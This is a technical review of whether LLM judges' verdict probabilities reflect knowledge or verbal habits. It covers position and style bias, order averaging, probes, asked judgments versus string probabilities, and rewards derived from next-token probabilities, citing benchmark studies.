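# Does asking a language model which answer is better elicit its knowledge or its verbal habits?

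## Reading a preference from a model's answer probabilities

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can both write text and grade it. In a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, a developer gives a model a question and two candidate answers and asks which answer is better. The model is called the *judge*, and its stated choice ("A" or "B") is its *verdict*. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noted that human graders are slow and expensive, and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Developers now use judges to rank models, catch bad outputs and produce training data for other models.

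A judge also assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and many pipelines use that probability as a measure of how much better one answer is. It may reflect both what the model has learned about good answers and habits of language, such as favoring the first option, the longer answer or the familiar phrase.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the vocabulary's size between roughly ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. Given a text, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields positive numbers that add up to one. These are the model's probabilities for the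 next token. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) about Germany's capital, a good model should put most of its probability on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and less again on "Paris". Bonn is wrong today, but it was West Germany's seat of government for decades, so plenty of old text gives it as the capital. The first phase of training teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, including their mistakes. High probability in this sense means "typical, not correct", as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* puts it.

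Models used as judges have usually also gone through a second training phase, in which developers adjust them toward replies that people preferred. All the models tested in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had gone through this phase. So the probability of "A" after a request for a verdict is more than a guess about how web pages continue, though how much more is an empirical question.

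### From the prompt to a verdict probability

Maiya and colleagues use a typical prompt. They list two items as Choice 1 and Choice 2, ask the model which has more of some quality, such as coherence, and tell it to answer with a single choice. They then compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" where the answer should begin. Other prompts use "A" and "B".

Those two tokens never receive all of the probability. Some goes to "The", to "Both", to a line break. The *verdict probability* leaves these out and gives one verdict's share of what remains:

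$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the model gives "A" 0.54, "B" 0.36 and everything else 0.10, the verdict probability of "A" is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) writes the same quantity by way of the *log-odds*, the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$f = \ln P(A) - \ln P(B), \qquad p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

Log-odds of zero mean indifference. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of 0.405, 0.80 to 1.386 and 0.99 to about 4.6. The softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same sum, so the sum cancels and $f$ is the difference between the two logits. For the same reason, forcing the model to choose between the two labels leaves $f$ unchanged in exact arithmetic. In practice, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* found a discrepancy of up to 0.31 log-odds for a Qwen model and much smaller ones for the other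 models.

A model may have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space, and *RBCorr* (2026) adds their probabilities before comparing answers. A more serious problem is that the division hides how much probability the verdict tokens had. A model that gives "A" 0.0054 and "B" 0.0036 also scores 0.60, although it would almost certainly have written something else. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that a forced reading in such cases mostly returns whichever answer came first. They also point out that the leading commercial judges do not expose their logits, so much of the evidence on verdict probabilities comes from smaller models whose weights are public.

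A judge model's answer probabilities hold some information that its most likely judgment alone does not. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared two ways of getting a verdict from GPT-4o and three small open models: taking the most likely judgment, or averaging all permitted judgments, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

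Much of that spread disappears if the judge writes out an explanation first. When GPT-4o ranked pairs on one benchmark, its verdict distribution had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. A verdict probability of 0.99 after written reasoning may therefore mean only that the reasoning ended in "A".

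### Separating an answer from its place in the prompt

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to several model judges in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 23.8%, and in 75.0% it favoured whichever answer came first. This tendency to choose an answer because of its position is called *position bias*. The test was hard, since even people sometimes could not tell the answers apart.

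Newer judges differ in the direction of their position bias as well as its size. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated the bias of three of them on a set of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a bias near zero, GPT-4o-mini moderately favored the answer shown second, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favored it, so no single correction could suit all three. Of 908 comparisons that the analysis classed as biased, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the answer shown second in both orders 794 times and the answer shown first in both orders once.

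The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and average the two preferences. This is *order averaging*, and it works most cleanly on log-odds. Suppose that the judge's log-odds for the first slot are the sum of a content effect $c$, which favours answer X over answer Y, and a slot effect $b$, which favours whatever stands first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, both build on this additive form. When X stands first, the two effects pull together; when Y stands first, the content effect changes sign:

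$$f_{X\,\text{first}} = b + c, \qquad f_{Y\,\text{first}} = b - c$$

Half the difference between the two readings is $c$, and half their sum is $b$.

Suppose a judge gives the first slot a probability of 0.80 when it holds answer X and 0.60 when it holds answer Y. The judge favors the first slot both times, but it also prefers X. In log-odds, the two probabilities are 1.386 and 0.405. The content effect is (1.386 − 0.405)/2 = 0.49, which converts back to a 62% preference for X. The slot effect is nearly twice as large, at (1.386 + 0.405)/2 = 0.90, so the judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 71% of the time.

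Many studies average the probabilities instead. Here X receives 0.80 in one order and 0.40 in the other, for a mean of 0.60, slightly below 62%. Liu and colleagues show that this shrinkage is systematic. Let $D$ be the judge's net leaning toward the first slot when the answers are equally good (in the example, 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42). For answers close in quality, averaging probabilities multiplies the log-odds preference by about $1-D^2$. In the example, this factor is 0.82, which reduces the log-odds from 0.49 to 0.40, equivalent to a probability of 0.60. A stronger bias shrinks the preference more. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, averaging keeps only about 36% of its sensitivity to quality, so the judge can seem unable to tell good answers from bad when its main problem may be position bias.

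The log-odds method cannot test its additive assumption on a single pair, because two readings determine two unknowns exactly and the formula returns an answer whether or not the assumption is true. The slot effect may vary from pair to pair, but it has to be the same in both orders of one pair. The risk of a misleading answer is greatest when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a judge gives the first slot 0.999 with X there and 0.99 with Y there, the log-odds method gives 76% for X, while averaging the probabilities gives barely above 50%. The 76% comes from a gap of less than one percentage point and is reliable only if the additive assumption holds for that pair.

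### Two readings of the same number

Suppose a model has a 62% preference for X after averaging over both answer orders. This preference could come from *latent knowledge*, which is information in the model about which answer is better, part of which affects its verdict. It could instead come from a *linguistic prior*, a learned leaning toward certain words, positions or styles that does not depend on which answer is better.

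Changing one thing at a time can separate a model's knowledge from its verbal habits. For example, if the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, answer X could be just "1989" and answer Y a well-written paragraph that gives the year as 1987.

If knowledge drives the verdict, the model still prefers X when the two answers swap places. If the model only has a habit of choosing one position, its preference switches to whichever answer is now there. *CalibraEval* (2024) tests both orders with both ways of labelling the answers, and requires an unbiased judge to prefer the same content in all four arrangements. But a judge that always prefers longer text also passes this test, because it picks Y, the longer answer, every time. Averaging over the two orders therefore removes a preference for a position but not a preference for a style.

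Changing the wording of the answers but not their dates can reveal a style habit. For example, Y can be shortened to "1987", or X can be padded with pleasant filler. A preference based on knowledge should stay the same, while one based on a stylistic prior should move toward the more polished text. Zheng and colleagues ran a version of this test with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, so the strength of the habit can vary widely between judges.

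The final test exchanges the two dates and changes as little else as possible, so that the graceful paragraph, Y, is now correct. If the model's preference reflects knowledge, it should switch to Y. If it reflects a style prior, it should barely move.

If the verdict does not change in this last test, the model may not know the date, or it may know the date and not use it. Telling these apart requires a separate test of what the model knows. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem when asked directly and still misjudge answers to it, apparently because the answers in the prompt misled it. On ten mathematics questions, each presented in two orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers first had it solve each problem alone and then put its solution into the prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 3. The sample is tiny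 and the model dates from 2023, but the result shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it in its verdict.

### What "better" is measured against

All of these tests need a standard of quality, and researchers use two. The first is human labels, where people compare the answers and a judge scores well when it agrees with them. The second is checkable correctness, where one answer passes a test or matches a known solution and the other does not.

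Human experts often disagree about which answer is better. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two experts agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. When experts who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its judgment, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of this disagreement is a difference of taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges on separate attributes such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Their attribute judgments were mostly the same, but they weighted the attributes differently, and for many pairs no fact determines which weighting is right.

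Human labels can also be simply wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that on hard problems human graders may favour an answer because it sounds plausible or is longer. If the judge model shares that preference, it will agree with the labels more often without being any better at recognising correct answers. High agreement with people therefore doesn't show whether the verdict probability reflects knowledge or verbal habits.

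Judging answers by correctness avoids this problem. It works for mathematics, code and factual questions but is little help in comparing condolence letters. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that theirs rejected some correct solutions because of formatting details, so they used a second model to filter those out.

Four benchmarks recur in the research, and they differ mainly in how they define the better answer.

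*MT-Bench*, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. The benchmark measures agreement with the preferences of educated people.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the worse answer usually looks better. For example, some pairs match a weak model's answer to the actual instruction with a polished answer to a similar but different one. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels. The researchers discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, so this selection partly explains poor scores by judges of that kind.

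*JudgeBench* has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. GPT-4o wrote both answers, which keeps the style similar. Tan and colleagues ask the judge for a verdict with the answers in each order and count contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, though this result applies only to judges from 2024.

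*RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), collects 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, across chat, safety and reasoning. They built it to test reward models, which score answers during training, but researchers also use it to test judges. Its "Chat Hard" part consists of all 419 LLMBar pairs plus 37 from MT-Bench, so results on Chat Hard and LLMBar are largely the same evidence. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is a harder version built on new human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

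### When a habit tracks quality

Both readings can be true of the same judge. A linguistic prior doesn't depend on which answer is better, but the features it responds to may correlate with quality in the pairs being compared. For example, people who know a subject often write about it fluently, so where that correlation holds, a judge that favours fluent text will be right more often than chance without any grasp of the subject.

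How well answer length predicts the preferred answer depends on the dataset. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a classifier to predict human labels from the lengths of the answers alone. It scored 0.96 on RewardBench 2, 0.80 on adversarial LLMBar, 0.62 on MT-Bench and 0.52 on JudgeBench, where 0.50 is chance. On adversarial LLMBar, the best length rule is to prefer the shorter answer, so a judge that favors longer answers, as judges commonly do, performs worse than chance there. Cao and colleagues also found that verbosity goes with the preferred answer in the Nectar dataset but with the rejected answer in PPE Best-of-K.

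Accuracy on ordinary data cannot show whether a model's preference reflects knowledge or verbal habits. Suppose the more fluent answer is better in 70% of pairs, and a judge that detects only fluency always gives that answer a probability of 0.70. The judge is right 70% of the time, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It fails only on pairs where the more fluent answer is worse, which is why much of the research depends on constructing such pairs.

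### Hidden states and probes

Another way to look for knowledge is to examine the computation that produces the verdict. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token, and it computes the logits from the last layer's hidden state. The middle layers may contain a fact about the answers that has little influence on the final choice between "A" and "B".

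A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read such a fact from the hidden states. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $k$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + k)}}$$

Researchers leave the judge unchanged and fit only the weights $w$, using pairs whose better answer they already know. They then test the probe on pairs not used in the fitting.

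Maiya and colleagues use *contrast pairs* to get a clearer signal. They give the model the same comparison twice, once ending with the claim that Choice 1 is better and once with the claim that Choice 2 is, and subtract one hidden state from the other. This cancels out whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic. They also subtract the average effect of the words "1" and "2". The remaining difference should reflect, among other things, which of the two claims fits what the model has learned. A probe can learn to read this difference from labels, or without labels by taking the direction in which the differences vary most, on the assumption that this direction reflects the model's preference.

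The subtraction leaves some unwanted cues in place. Whether the named choice is the longer answer also changes between the two prompts, so that information remains, and a probe may rely on it just as a verdict can.

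## Asked judgments compared with the probabilities of the texts themselves

A language model can be asked to say which of two texts is better. It also assigns a probability to each text, which a program can compute without asking for a judgment. Researchers compare the model's answers with these probabilities to see whether its stated preferences match those implicit in its predictions.

The *string probability* of a text $S$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, each based on the tokens before it:

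$$P(S)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Much of the evidence comes from *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". Because only the verb changes, a difference between the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences mostly reflects the verb's grammar.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, define both measurements for a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$. The direct preference is the difference between the log string probabilities:

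$$\Delta_{\text{Direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.02, and the remaining words are equally probable in both sentences, the log probability of the sentence with "are" is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10.

For the asked preference, the prompt lists the sentences as 1 and 2 and asks which is better. Prompt $p_1$ puts $S_1$ first and prompt $p_2$ puts $S_2$ first:

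$$\Delta_{\text{Meta}}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(\log P(\text{“1”}\mid p_1)-\log P(\text{“2”}\mid p_1)\big)+\big(\log P(\text{“2”}\mid p_2)-\log P(\text{“1”}\mid p_2)\big)\Big]$$

This is order averaging on log-odds. For both measurements, the sign gives the preferred sentence and the size gives the strength of the preference.

### Early evidence for the direct measurement

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers to questions with the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words ("The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview"), judging single sentences and choosing between two sentences. With few exceptions,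 the direct probabilities did at least as well as the answers. The two measurements agreed less as the task moved away from predicting the next word and as the prompts became less direct.

Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a high probability as the next word. If someone instead asks the model which word is most likely to come next, the question is more text to process, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that its answer will match its original prediction. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

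Hu and Levy relate this gap to a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. They suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance. On this view, a model that answers a grammar question wrongly may still have learned the rule.

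### Whether answers track the model's own probabilities

Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with only one sentence in each pair grammatical. They tried eight ways of asking, five of which showed both sentences and three of which showed one at a time. All the models beat chance, both when asked and when scored by the probabilities they gave the sentences. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, and larger ones did better when asked.

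Yet the two methods agreed only weakly about individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, on a scale where 0 means two sets of answers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 means they agree completely. Suppose each method is right on 90% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs, because both are usually right. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, and each method would share only about a third of its errors with the other.

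Weak agreement does not rule out *introspection*, which here means that a model's answers draw on its own string probabilities in a way that another model's answers could not. If a model introspects, its answers should predict its own probabilities best. To test this, Song and colleagues correlated each model's asked preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model, concentrating on the 294 pairs on which the models did not all agree.

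A model's judgments can match its own probabilities better than another model's without introspection. Models trained on similar text have similar preferences, and every model is more similar to itself than to any other. In the same way, a student's guesses about grammar might predict a classmate's writing better than a stranger's, without any access to the classmate's mind. It is therefore more informative to compare a model with a near-copy of itself. The OLMo family includes such near-copies, which have the same design and training data but saw the data in a different random order.

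The copies predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. Across all 1,048 pairs, an OLMo model's answers correlated with the direct preferences of other OLMo models at 0.362 on average, and with its own at 0.363. In the full set of models, answers tracked the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so the answers carried information about language. But once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of an equally similar model.

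Grammar might be hard to introspect about, so a second experiment tested word prediction, the task that models train on. Each of its 4,000 items offered two possible last words. Half the items came from Wikipedia and recent news, and on these the models chose the original word almost every time by either method. The other half were nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which had no right answer, so shared knowledge of the facts could not make the two measurements agree. The result was the same for all four kinds of text.

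The near-copies make this a strict test but limit what it can detect, because their string preferences were almost the same as the original model's. Even a model that did draw on its own probabilities would have predicted them only slightly better than its copy's. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result. The finding concerns the source of the answers rather than their accuracy, since a model can judge grammar well without drawing on the probabilities it would use to write.

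Other experiments have pointed toward self-access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. Song and colleagues reply that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model does predict itself better, because it has access to its own learned concepts, but that this does not require any awareness of its own processing. In the setups studied in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), however, a linear probe matched the model's own performance using only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. A correct self-report in such a setup may therefore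 reflect only the input, and is weak evidence that the model examined anything inside itself.

### When asking works better

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found that several models do much better when asked for a judgment than when assessed by the probabilities they assign to the texts. This would not be expected if string probability were a clean measure of competence.

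Pasternak tested language models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both replies are grammatical, and only the question makes one better. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, covering six kinds of emphasis, and marked the stressed word in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. For each pair, he compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, asked the model to choose between them, and asked a yes-or-no question about each one separately.

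String probability beat chance in every model and beat asking in the smaller ones, but the forced choice won by a wide margin in the larger Gemma 4 models. The highest score in the experiment, 95.3%, came from asking the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to choose. When Pasternak removed the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contained some unintended cues, but far too few to explain the main results.

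Pasternak suggests that the models know where emphasis belongs but rarely add it unprompted. If so, both sentences have a low string probability, and the difference between their probabilities partly reflects formatting habits. A model asked to choose between the sentences does not have to produce the formatting.

If this explanation is right, stranger formatting should hurt string probability more than forced choice. Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random punctuation, mirrored around the stressed word, so that "swam" might appear as "@:#swam#:@". Accuracy fell overall, but less for forced choice, even after he adjusted for each method's starting score. Forced choice significantly beat string probability in 5 of 34 combinations of model and prompt with the usual markers, and in 12 with the random ones. String probability still beat chance in every model, so what the models had learned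 about emphasis extended to markers they had presumably never seen.

Pasternak compares the two measurements to production and comprehension in people. String probability measures how likely a model is to write a sentence, while a question tests how it judges a sentence it reads. These abilities may rest on different information, and neither has to be the model's "real" knowledge. That would explain why the two methods make different errors and why Song and colleagues found no special link between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

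The results fit this interpretation but do not establish it, because two noisy measurements of the same knowledge would also agree weakly. The difference between reading and writing cannot be the whole explanation either. The yes-or-no questions also placed the sentence in the prompt, yet they produced the worst results, close to chance with random markers. Seeing both sentences side by side seems to matter a great deal, although Pasternak allows that better yes-or-no prompts might have helped. The study also covers only one feature of language.

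### Surface form competition

Minimal pairs are an unusually favorable case for string probability because the two sentences share nearly all their wording. Two answers to a user's question can differ in every word, in which case string probability also measures how common each phrasing is.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is correct but not an option. Probabilities must add up to one, so every correct phrasing takes probability from the others, and a rare phrasing like "whirlpool bath" gets little. A wrong option with a common name can then get more probability than the right one.

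Their correction asks how much more probable the question makes an answer. They divide the answer's probability after the question $x$ by its probability after a short, generic text from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and "cup" has 0.05, so "cup" is the answer with the higher raw string probability. After the generic text alone, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.10. The question therefore doubles the probability of "whirlpool bath" (0.02/0.01 = 2) and halves that of "cup" (0.05/0.10 = 0.5). These ratios are the corrected scores, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score.

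Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions with the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The correction gave the best result, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. On one set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Another test removed the competition between wordings by reversing cause and effect. Instead of comparing the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because", it compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each of them, so the scored text was the same for both options. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20, which made the ending roughly 55 times less probable though its meaning hardly changed. In the reversed order, the same change left the score at about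 −12.

The reversal helped less across the whole dataset. Accuracy using raw string probability improved in four of the eight models, stayed the same in one and fell in three, including the largest. Holtzman and colleagues note that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Even so, the example shows how the mechanism works more clearly than the averages show that it matters.

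Dividing out familiarity can also remove useful information. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the correction lowered the largest model's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Many of the test's wrong options are strange even out of context, so a preference for ordinary text helps the model reject them.

Differences in length also make string probabilities hard to compare, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If each has a probability of 0.5, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less probable. Researchers therefore often compare answers by their average log probability per token.

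Comparing the probabilities from two models can reverse the bias toward short answers. *LaSeR* (2025) examined a reward that divides the probability a trained model assigns to a whole solution by the probability a reference model assigns to it. Across 32 solutions to one competition problem, longer solutions tended to receive higher rewards. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are generally longer than right ones, so this reward is a poor guide to which solution is better.

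Asking the model for a verdict keeps an answer's length and rare wording from directly lowering its score, because the model chooses between the labels "A" and "B", which stay the same whatever the answers say. The model can still favor an answer because it is long or its wording is familiar, but only through the model's judgment of the answer.

### Knowledge in one debate, habit in another

Linguists who study language models often treat the probability a model assigns to a string as its knowledge, and its answer to a direct question as an imperfect report of that knowledge. Critics of model judges tend to treat string probability as a habit that contaminates the verdict, which they hope expresses what the model knows about quality. For example, a judge may favor text with low *perplexity*, meaning text to which the model assigns high probability.

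The two groups ask about different things. Grammar depends on how people use a language, so a model that has learned which sentences people write has learned much of its grammar. But usage alone doesn't determine whether an answer is good. In the earlier example about the Berlin Wall, a fluent paragraph with the wrong year could easily be more typical of human writing than a bare "1989".

String probabilities cannot be used in general to decide whether a model's verdicts are correct. When the two disagree, the verdict may fail to reflect something the model has learned, or it may be correctly unaffected by how familiar the wording is.

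### A reward inside next-token probabilities

Some researchers treat a model's ordinary predictions as a measure of quality. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward model, which developers can extract without further training.

Their argument uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from examples of expert behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Writing becomes a series of choices, one token at a time, and the expert is more likely to choose tokens that lead to higher total reward. Li and colleagues show that fitting this picture to a set of texts is mathematically the same problem as training a model to predict them. A trained model's logits can therefore stand for the long-run value of each possible token. The reward for one token is its logit minus the value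 of the position it leads to. When these rewards are added up over an answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave

$$r(y)=\alpha\log P(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share $V(x)$, so the one with the higher string probability always gets the higher reward. In its theoretical form, this reward therefore has all the problems of raw string probability. For example, it would rank "bathtub" above "whirlpool bath" because "bathtub" is more common.

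The link to quality depends on the assumption that experts wrote the training text and that their choices were close to optimal for the true reward. This is plausible for a collection of carefully chosen answers, but much less so for the web. Li and colleagues acknowledge that answers common in the training data receive a higher reward.

They also prove that the resulting preferences differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log probabilities for any token. This limit is loose for long answers. The difference can never exceed 1, so with $\alpha=1$ and an answer of 500 tokens, the limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004, which means the model must match the expert's probability for every token to within about 0.4%.

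The practical results are better than these objections might suggest. Li and colleagues compared their reward with asked judgments from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the RM-Bench benchmark. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from token probabilities | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
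| Asking whether the second answer is better | 70.3% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| Asking whether a single answer is good | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

On average, the new reward beat both ways of asking and scored slightly higher than the best of four specially trained reward models (70.1%). But it fell to chance on the hard comparisons, as we would expect if it measured familiar style. Three of the four trained models scored below 50% on those comparisons, so the weakness is not limited to string probability. Most of the gain came from chat, where the new reward scored 84.7% and asking about a single answer scored 60.1%. In mathematics, the new reward scored 56.7% and asking about a single answer scored 58.5%.

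Asking the model to compare two answers was also a weak baseline. The prompt told the model to reply "NO" if the answers were equally good, which biases the verdict toward the first answer.

The benchmark also did not test the reward in the formula. Li and colleagues gave the first token full weight and reduced the weight by 7% with each further token, to a minimum of 3% of the full weight. In a 500-token answer, the first 49 tokens therefore count about as much as the other 451 combined. The model had also gone through instruction tuning, so we can't tell from its score what next-token training alone would provide.

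Two other results suggest that the reward is useful. First, it changes with instructions. It picked the answer academic users preferred 76.9% of the time when the system prompt was written for them, but only 30.4% of the time when the prompt was for entertainment. A fixed bias toward familiar phrases would not produce this shift. Second, Li and colleagues used the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They did not compare this with training on any other reward. In the example they print, the model before this training drifts into irrelevant computer code. A reward for probable text might correct that even if it could not distinguish sound proofs from unsound ones.

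Li and colleagues present asked judgments as a special case of their theory, because the probability of a verdict is also a next-token probability, and they say the theory justifies these judgments too. But on RM-Bench, asked judgments often disagree with judgments based on the same model's probabilities for the texts themselves. A theory that supports both methods gives no reason to trust one over the other when they disagree.

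## Experiments that vary the order, the labels and the way the verdict is read

Experiments can also leave both answers unchanged and vary only which answer comes first, which letter stands for it, or when a program reads the verdict. The quality of the answers stays the same, so knowledge of quality cannot explain a change in the verdict.

Format is easier to study by experiment than length or style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that swapping the answers is enough to measure the effect of order, but that correcting for a fixed property of an answer, such as its length, depends on the analyst's prior assumptions.

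### A slot or a letter

In most prompts the first answer is also labeled A, so a judge that favors it may be responding to its position or to its letter. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, separated these two effects. They asked a small version of Meta's Llama 2 whether snippets of movie reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model classified all of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

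The model might have favored positive words, the last option or the letter B. Papadatos and Freedman first swapped the words so that B meant negative. The model leaned toward "Negative", which ruled out a preference for positive words. They then listed B above A, and the model still leaned toward B, which ruled out a preference for the last option.

Finally, they replaced the letters with P and N. The model then correctly classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones. The dataset has equal numbers of each, so overall accuracy rose from about 58% to about 86%. The model could evidently tell the reviews apart, but its accuracy with the first prompt showed little of that ability. Some of the gain may have come from the new letters, since they are the initials of "positive" and "negative".

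Papadatos and Freedman could not explain the preference for B. One reader suggested that exam writers tend to make B the right answer and that the model imitates them. If so, models trained on the same text should share the preference. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023; a different Zheng from the one behind MT-Bench) tested 20 models and found no consistent pattern among those trained on the same text. They suspect that training data, model size and other settings interact.

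The main test used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D instead lowered it to 41.2%.

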